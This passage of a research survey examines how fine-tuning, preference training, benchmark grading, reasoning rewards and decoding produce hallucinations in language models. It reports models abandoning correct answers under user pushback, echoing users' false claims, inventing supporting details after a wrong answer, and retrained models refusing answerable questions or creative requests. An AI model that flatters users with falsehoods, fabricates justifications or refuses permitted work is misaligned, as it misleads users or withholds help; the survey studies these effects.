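They then trained three models on trivia questions with written answers. The first was trained to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it did so more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but attached to random questions, and it declined about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

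This is direct evidence for the behaviour-cloning argument, since changing only the answers to unfamiliar training questions changed how the models responded when they lacked the answer. It is compatible with the results on random codes, because Kaplan and colleagues measured only whether the model forgot facts it had known. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a wrong birthday either by damaging the model's access to the right date or by teaching it to give a date when it never knew the right one.

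### Ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning data consists of longer answers that mix many facts with advice, explanation and style. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied such data, first by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two sets of biographies. The base model wrote one set on its own and the other with a search tool. An automatic check found that 39.1% of the facts were correct in the first set and 55.4% in the second. Yet the model fine-tuned on the more accurate set did slightly worse afterwards, with 35.7% of its facts correct, against 37.9% for the model fine-tuned on the first set.

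The gap was much larger in preference tuning. Only 23.5% of the model's facts were correct after it was trained to prefer search-assisted biographies to its own, compared with 41.6% after it was trained to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies.

FLAME applies this idea to general instructions. For questions that call for facts, the base model writes the training answers, guided by a few human examples. For other instructions, such as requests for stories, training uses human answers. With Llama 2 70B, this raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%, and the model followed instructions about as well as before.

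However, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found no benefit from applying FLAME to Qwen 3 4B. They point out that a model's own answers can contain falsehoods, which training may reinforce. This may be a bigger problem for smaller models because they know less.

Becker and colleagues instead checked human-written answers one claim at a time. They asked the base model five questions about each factual claim, sampled two answers to each, and kept the claim if the model recalled it consistently. About a fifth of the claims failed, so even ordinary instruction data contains many claims that a small base model can't reliably recall. An outside model then rewrote the answers without the failed claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it remained.

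They also varied the share of known claims directly, keeping the prompts and the numbers of answers and refusals the same.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies refused, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Almost all of the improvement came between 50% and 100%. All three models were trained on the same 302 refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. This fits the finding from Kang and colleagues that refusals teach a model when to decline only if its other training answers stay within what it knows. The training answers at 100% also contained more claims on average, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

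Few of these experiments used large models. Lin and colleagues used one with 70 billion weights, and Dang and colleagues ran a supplementary check on one with 32 billion, but most of the others had 8 billion or fewer. The effect could be weaker in frontier models, which have stored far more facts. It is also harder to tell whether these models lack a fact, because Calderon and colleagues showed that they often fail to recall facts they have stored. Training on those facts may not have the same effect as training on facts they lack. Developers also now try to avoid the problem. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 matched its fine-tuning examples to what it had learned in pre-training.

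### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Removing unknown facts from the training data prevents some harm but doesn't teach a model what to do when it lacks an answer. Gekhman and colleagues instead kept the unfamiliar questions and changed their answers to "I don't know", using a training set in which half the facts were unknown. At the early stopping point, the resulting model was correct on 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 43.0% for a model trained on the original answers. After 50 passes through the data, the model taught to say "I don't know" was still at 61.8%, while the other had fallen to 38.8%.

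But the retrained model answered only 58.7% of the questions. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about 36 correctly and 22 incorrectly, and declined 41, whereas the ordinary model answered 43 correctly and 57 incorrectly. The change removed about 35 wrong answers and 7 right ones. This is worthwhile for someone looking up a drug dose, but less so for someone playing a quiz.

Becker and colleagues found a similar drawback. Their model refused 79.1% of unanswerable questions in one test, up from 50.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, but 37% of its refusals were to answerable questions. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, which did not call for factual accuracy. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell by half, a loss that would not show up in a score that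 counts refusals as correct.

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey by Zhang and colleagues, objects that annotators can't tell what a model knows. When they write "I don't know" as an example answer, they are recording their own ignorance or guessing at the model's. If the model did know the answer, training on that example teaches it to withhold knowledge.

This objection is strong against refusals written by hand, but weaker against refusals chosen by testing the model. Zucchet and colleagues found that their small models were less confident about people they had never seen than about people they had, so there may be an internal signal that training can link to "I don't know". Testing what a model knows takes a lot of computation, though, and Gekhman and colleagues ran theirs 170 times for each question. The results also apply only to the model tested, so another base model needs its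 own labels. Goldberg concludes that developers need reinforcement learning, which can reward a model more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly.

### Comparing the base model with its fine-tuned checkpoints

Asking the base model and the fine-tuned checkpoint about the same facts can show whether fine-tuning produced an error, but the two models need different prompts. A base model may not answer a bare question as a fine-tuned model will, so researchers usually give it a few example questions with answers first. These examples also indicate how long an answer should be and whether the model may decline to answer.

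In FLAME, the Llama 2 70B base model got 53.1% of its facts right when given five example biographies, compared with 44.7% after fine-tuning on human answers. Some of this drop may come from the fine-tuned model's longer answers, because a model that writes more has to include less familiar details. The base model gave about 15 correct facts and 14 wrong ones per biography, while the fine-tuned model gave 21 and 27. Short questions with a single answer largely avoid this effect of length.

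Testing a model by prompting can also understate how much it has forgotten. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 15,000 general instructions and found that its accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below the base model's and 7.4 points below the best score reached in any of their training runs. Fine-tuning had made the model better at answering in the required format, which masked some of the loss. A fine-tuned model that matches its base model may therefore still have forgotten some facts.

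The best control is a second copy of the base model, fine-tuned in the same format on known facts only. Researchers can then ask both fine-tuned models the same question without examples, and a difference between their answers is much more likely to come from the unknown facts. Someone who can't train a model can instead give the base and fine-tuned models the same solved examples before the question, and repeat this with several different sets, because a model can get a "maybe known" fact right with one set of examples and wrong with another.

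If the base model never gives the right date, fine-tuning can't have made it forget the date, but it may still have taught the model to guess. A test of this should include some solved examples that end in "I don't know", so that the base model has a chance to decline, but how often it declines will probably depend on how many examples end that way. Stronger evidence comes from changing the answers to unfamiliar training questions, as Kang and colleagues did, and seeing whether the retrained model still invents a date.

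## Reinforcement learning, human preferences and the reward for guessing

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so a suitable reward could teach the model to say "I don't know" where its guesses tend to be wrong. Many rewards don't teach this. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, and training for reasoning often scores only the final answer. Rewarding a model in any of these ways could lead it to give a false answer where it used to answer correctly or admit ignorance, or could just leave an older error in place.

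### Rewards for agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, produces a hallucination when the model presents a user's mistake as fact. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user added "but I'm really not sure". When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, users attributed famous poems to the wrong poet, such as John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. The assistants often repeated the false attribution, although they could name the right poet when asked directly, so a gap in the training data can't explain those errors.

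To see whether human ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response they preferred. People also tended to prefer more truthful responses, but no single feature changed the probability that they preferred a response by more than about 6%.

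The preference model used to train Claude 2 had similarly mixed effects. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the test shows how well a very persuasive falsehood can score rather than what happens in ordinary training. Some forms of sycophancy did increase during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that training began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages had probably contributed.

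Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They analysed training that seeks high rewards while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

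where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high rewards, and $Z_x(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A response to a user's false claim can either agree with it or correct it. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing responses, divided by its average over the correcting ones. If this ratio is 3, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 43% of the time after training, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 3% of the time. This kind of preference training amplifies the starting model's existing tendency to agree, and has little effect where the model almost always corrects the user.

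Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real rewards favour agreement. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, though it would not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

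The human judgments themselves may be less biased than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of preference data and found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### Which stage makes a model sycophantic

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three kinds of test on three small open models after each stage of training. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores as percentages.

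| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
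| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Only the test of abandoned answers necessarily involves false statements, since a model can flatter someone or agree with their opinion without saying anything false. On that test, preference tuning lowered the scores of two models and raised OLMo 3's by 3.3 points.

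Fine-tuning appears to reduce abandoned answers in all three models, but the comparison with the base model is misleading for SmolLM3. Its score fell to 24.5% after midtraining, and fine-tuning then more than doubled it. Human preferences may also have had an indirect effect, because larger assistants that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. When a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, every base model moved towards B. The base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Much of the effect didn't depend on authority, since merely saying that B was one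 of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

The second behaviour appeared when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. When the user's objection named a wrong alternative, the later checkpoints adopted it on 61–100% of questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Tülu 3 gave way to an objection that named no alternative most often straight after fine-tuning, and less often after preference tuning, whereas OLMo 2 gave way more often after every stage.

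These results seem to conflict with the tests by Yang and colleagues, in which base models often abandoned their answers. Those tests used increasingly forceful rebuttals, including false justifications and citations, and another model judged the written replies. Yao and colleagues used a single objection with no argument and read the answer from the model's probabilities. A base model may keep its answer after a bare objection but change it after a persuasive argument, and its replies in a long conversation are harder to judge.

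If an assistant adopts a wrong answer that was already in the prompt, its base model might have done the same. In that case, alignment only failed to remove the error. If the assistant drops a correct answer because the user objects without giving a reason, the error more likely comes from alignment, though the cause may be fine-tuning rather than preference training.

### Grading that gives no credit for abstaining

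A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question usually loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the same is true of language models, because most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns none. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

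They reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score below a fair response containing a hallucination. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, which may occasionally mark a bluff as correct and so reward guessing even more.

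OpenAI's companion article to that work gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. An older reasoning model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that a change in grading caused the drop in errors.

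Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering. Each question would state a threshold $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. The expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident would then expect $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ points from answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same guess would be worth 0.6 points.

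A confidence threshold of 0.5, with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, reverses the SimpleQA ranking. Per hundred questions, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Even the newer model would have scored slightly higher by declining every question, although neither model was told about such a penalty.

Without a stated threshold, a developer has to choose one compromise between missing answers and wrong answers, and no imperfect model will be best for every purpose. A stated threshold lets the same model adjust its caution to each question. Kalai and colleagues also want these rules added to established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if every other test still rewarded guessing.

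### Rewards for hedging

Real answers can also express partial confidence. In his 2023 talk, John Schulman described a reward scheme with five outcomes: 1 point for a confident right answer, 0.5 for a hedged right answer, 0 for abstaining, −2 for a hedged wrong answer and −4 for a confident wrong answer. The expected scores are

$$\text{confident}=p-4(1-p)=5p-4,$$

$$\text{hedged}=0.5p-2(1-p)=2.5p-2.$$

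Both are zero at $p=0.8$, and the hedged score is always half the confident score.

| Probability of being right | Confident answer | Hedged answer | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 80% confidence, and a confident answer then scores higher than a hedged one. Below 80%, abstaining is best. Hedging is never the single best choice, so a model that learned to maximise this reward would gain nothing by hedging.

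Reducing the penalty for a hedged wrong answer from 2 points to 1 would change that, making hedging the best choice when the model's confidence is between about 67% and 86%. Whether a reward with a hedged category teaches a model to express doubt therefore depends on the exact point values.

This arithmetic shows which answers a reward favours, but not what any particular model learned. Kalai and colleagues mainly use their argument about grading to explain why errors that began in pre-training survive alignment, though they add that alignment may make some of these errors worse. Showing that alignment creates errors requires comparing the same model before and after a stage of training.

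### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them partly on problems whose answers a program can check. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, the exam-style grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise becomes the training signal.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect on four open models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and added an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. They then tested the models on questions with no valid answer. Some were mathematics problems with a necessary fact removed, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

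After reinforcement learning, refusals fell in every model on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before the training and 8% afterwards. This drop is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create hallucinations. But the model had already failed to refuse 70% of these problems before the training, so most of the later failures probably didn't originate in this stage. The test also counted only the exact words "I don't know" in the final answer as a refusal, so it would have missed a reply that explained what information was lacking.

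Shi and colleagues largely reversed the effect by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for declining them. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 81% on the same mathematics test and from 1% to 94% on the factual one. Accuracy on most answerable mathematics tests fell by 5 points or less, but some scores on a small competition test fell by as much as 10. The smallest model hardly improved on the mathematics tests until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

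The factual result is less impressive than it looks, partly because every answerable question in the evaluation was mathematical. The evaluation therefore doesn't measure how often the retrained models would refuse factual questions they could have answered. Declining an impossible question is also different from a model recognising that it hasn't learned an ordinary fact. A question about someone's birthday has an answer, but its wording doesn't indicate whether the model knows it.

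OpenAI (2025) reported a related pattern in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. It compared the two models with the earlier o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, which contains questions about public facts about people.

| Model | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
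| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results partly to its size, since smaller models know less. It said that o3 made more claims overall than o1, and so produced more right answers and more wrong ones, but that it needed more research to understand why. If the PersonQA accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of them, compared with 8% for o3. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. Grading that counts only right answers would rank o3 higher, but subtracting a point for each error would give o1 a score of 31 and o3 a score of 26.

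These figures fit the claim that training for reasoning encourages guessing, but they can't establish it. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning for all three models and didn't report results from before that training. One reasoning model hallucinated more than another, and the cause could be a different base model, different training data or a different reward.

The gpt-5-thinking-mini model also reasons before answering, yet it abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions, so a reasoning model need not guess as often as o4-mini did. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning helped frontier models recall facts they had stored, especially rare ones. Neither result shows that reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, because neither compares one model before and after that training. The reward is a more likely explanation for lost refusals than reasoning itself, since Shi and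 colleagues restored most of them by changing the training problems and what counted as a correct response.

### Confidence before and after alignment

Alignment can also change how confident a model is without changing its answer. GPT-4's calibration worsened during reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's technical report (2023), the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. A developer could therefore rely more safely on the base model's probabilities than on the assistant's.

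More recent open models show a similar increase in confidence. Yao and colleagues measured how far a model's preferred answer led the runner-up. Alignment multiplied this lead, measured on a logarithmic scale, by about 2 to 20, depending on the model and test. In the released models, the median probability of the preferred answer was between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy. On three of the four tests, accuracy changed by only a few points. In OLMo 2 the lead grew at every stage, while in Tülu 3 it grew during fine-tuning and preference tuning but not during the final reinforcement learning. So stages other than reinforcement learning can also make a model overconfident.

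Suppose a base model assigns a 60% probability to a wrong date, and alignment raises this to 95%. If decoding always picks the most probable answer, the model gives the same wrong date before and after alignment. The error predates alignment, but alignment has made the probability less useful as a warning. Alignment could create an error if the base model would have abstained at 60% and the aligned model answers. The multiple-choice tests don't measure this because they don't include abstention as an option.

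Greater confidence also complicates measurements of sycophancy. A user's suggestion changes the answer only if it outweighs the model's initial preference for its own answer. A more confident assistant may therefore resist more false suggestions than its base model while giving them just as much weight. It will also be less likely to accept a correction when its first answer was wrong.

### How far abstention has improved

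*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led the original results with 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, mainly because it was more accurate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

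By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with a score of 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and had the highest accuracy, at 67%. These scores are a large improvement in less than a year, but better abstention accounts for only part of it. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a model with 67% accuracy that always guessed would score 34, so abstentions and partial answers added about 9 points to Claude Fable 5.1's score. They added at least 14 points to GPT-6 Astra's, because its accuracy was no higher than 65% and always guessing would have given it at most 30.

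The benchmark's separate "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. The lowest in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that didn't use reasoning. In earlier results from 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 as the lowest, at 17%, which is further evidence that reasoning models can avoid many wrong guesses.

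Claude Fable 5.1, one of the most knowledgeable models available in September 2026, failed to give a right answer to 33% of the questions. Its scores imply that it answered about 24% of all the questions incorrectly, so its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was roughly 73%. The benchmark tests only finished models, so it can't show whether alignment caused these guesses or failed to prevent them.

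## Errors that arise while the model is generating

After training, the weights stay fixed, but an answer still depends on the rule that chooses each token and on the text the model is continuing, which includes the prompt and everything the model has written so far. If either causes a false answer to a question the model usually gets right, the error originates in inference. Either can also lead the model to state a falsehood that training had already made the most likely answer.

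### Temperature and sampling

Huang and colleagues attribute hallucinations to high temperature, while Lamba and colleagues attribute them to low temperature. Both can be right, because lowering the temperature favours whichever answer the model already ranks first, whether it is true or false. Setting the temperature to $T$ raises the ratio between any two tokens' original probabilities to the power $1/T$. A token that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1 is four times as likely at 0.5, but only about 1.4 times as likely at 2. The table shows more temperatures for the earlier example, in which three candidate answers have original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

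| Temperature | Likeliest answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Raising the temperature does little to help when the true answer is ranked second, because temperature doesn't change the order of the candidates. In a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, it also shifts probability to unsuitable ones, which is why Huang and colleagues consider it risky. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but can't make up for missing or wrong knowledge (*Toward Epistemic Stability*, 2026).

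Over many questions, whether greedy decoding or sampling is more accurate depends on the model's calibration. Suppose that on questions like this one the first answer is right 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. Greedy decoding is then right 60% of the time, while sampling is right $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=46\%$ of the time at temperature 1 and about 40% at temperature 2. So for a calibrated model Huang and colleagues are right on average, but Lamba and colleagues are right about the 40% of questions on which greedy decoding gives the same false answer every time.

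In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that base models made more factual errors with nucleus sampling than with greedy decoding, but produced less repetitive text. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. To reduce the errors, they shrank this set as each sentence went on, because they hypothesized that randomness does more harm late in a sentence.

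Temperature matters much less in most recent tests. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026), a benchmark of conversations in which models have to cite sources, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared the same two settings on 1,094 questions and found that the share with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point across four open models. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models were similarly stable, but Falcon-7B, a small older model, got considerably worse as the temperature rose.

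One likely reason is the high confidence that Yao and colleagues found in aligned models. If an answer has a probability of 95%, sampling at temperature 1 will produce a different answer only one time in twenty.

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, by more than 60% for some small models. But it tested only questions that the models had first answered correctly, so there were no wrong answers for a higher temperature to correct.

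Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models at four temperatures. A temperature above zero gave the lowest rate of fabricated answers in 53% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. This result doesn't support Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models, because three of the four settings were above zero. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would do best about 75% of the time. Zero did best in 47% of the combinations, nearly twice the 25% expected by chance. However, some models fell into endless repetition far more often at zero than at 1.

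### How one false claim leads to another

Everything a model writes becomes part of the text it continues, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether a series of flights connected two cities. The correct answer was always yes in the first set and always no in the other two. A model that answered wrongly therefore had to support its answer with a specific false claim, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight.

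GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) When asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it answered no. Overall, GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, but it rejected 87% of its own false claims when they were presented separately. ChatGPT answered 39.9% correctly and rejected 67% of its false claims. These rejection rates may be somewhat high because the right response was always to reject the claim, so a model that generally tends to answer no would appear to recognise more of its mistakes.

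Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the models answering before they work through the question. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. A network can do only a limited amount of computation per token, and questions such as whether a large number is prime need more. The model therefore often starts with the wrong answer and then writes an explanation to fit it. This may also explain some of the errors that Ravichander and colleagues found on similar senator questions.

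Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rates to at most 10% on the prime number questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 hardly helped.

The false factorisation originates in inference, since the model would probably not have produced it if it had not already answered "no". The "no" is harder to classify, because asking the model to show its working first would often have prevented it, but the tendency to answer before explaining comes from training.

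Exposure bias, a model's lack of practice in continuing from its own errors, is the usual explanation for why models build on mistakes instead of correcting them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of past errors directly. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and had the model add that word's number to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, yet even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts.

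Long outputs contain more errors partly because they have more steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, even if its mistakes are independent. With snowballing, the error rate also rises after a mistake. To measure this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as they added more errors, even for very large models that were nearly perfect when the history was correct. Because only the history changed, the experiment shows that earlier mistakes cause later ones. It doesn't show whether exposure bias is the reason, because testing that would require changing the training.

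Longer answers follow a similar pattern. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that Qwen3 models were more likely to make an unsupported claim straight after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio between these two rates rose from 1.08 for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, to 1.71 for one with 8 billion. The larger model's error rate was 29% after a supported claim and about 50% after an unsupported one. Some of this gap may arise because an answer reaches a run of obscure details that the model would have got wrong anyway.

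On one benchmark, evidence supported 37% of the claims made by the smallest Qwen3 model and 75% of those made by the largest. Larger models made fewer errors, but their errors came in clusters. Chakrabarti's conclusion that larger models are less reliable is therefore misleading.

### Whether reasoning models recover

Reasoning models can check their work and go back, and they cope well with some kinds of earlier mistake. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 with a history full of errors as with a correct one. But their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the effect of the errors without noticing them. Models without this kind of reasoning also did better when the researchers deleted the history. For ordinary conversation, however, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026)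 cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover after making a mistake.

A model can have trouble recovering from a mistake in its own reasoning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave open models a wrong first step as if they had written it. Accuracy typically fell by 3.7% to 11.4%, although Qwen3-235B was unaffected.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning. On school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases even though their written reasoning still led to a wrong result. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so far more often, in 43% of cases on those problems and 82% on harder ones.

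The same models rarely gave the right answer when their own reasoning had gone wrong. R1-8B's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the school problems, and its final answer was still right on only about one in nine of those (1.9% of all the school problems). The other models did no better. These figures understate recovery because they leave out mistakes that a model corrected before finishing its reasoning. Even so, a model's own mistakes are likely to be plausible to it, and so harder to detect than an error like 3 + 4 = 6.

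*TuringSpace* (2026) shows how an early error can persist through long reasoning. It tested open models on interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block bots, then examined the failed attempts. The models questioned their first misreading of the screen at least once in 89.4% of these attempts, but abandoned it in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts a model worked out the correct solution, and in 36 of those it returned to its original mistake. The sample excludes attempts in which a model corrected itself and solved the puzzle, so the study doesn't measure how often models recover overall. It does show that a model expressing doubt, for example by writing "wait", is poor evidence that it has corrected a mistake.

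Longer reasoning can make a guess look better supported. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b declined to answer a question about a researcher's award when it reasoned briefly. When it reasoned for longer, it suggested a year, invented supporting details and gave a wrong answer.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning models on examples that contain a wrong solution, an admission of the mistake and then the right solution. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on artificial mistakes, even varied and plausible ones, was not enough to make models correct themselves. Reinforcement learning is more promising because the model trains on its own mistakes. However, Atmakuru and Goyal showed that rewarding the final answer can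 also reinforce false claims in the steps leading to it.

### When memory overrides the prompt

A model can also ignore information in the prompt because its weights make a different answer more likely. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars, but the answer given is "Paris". This could be because the training data linked those games with Paris thousands of times, while the document mentions Mars once.

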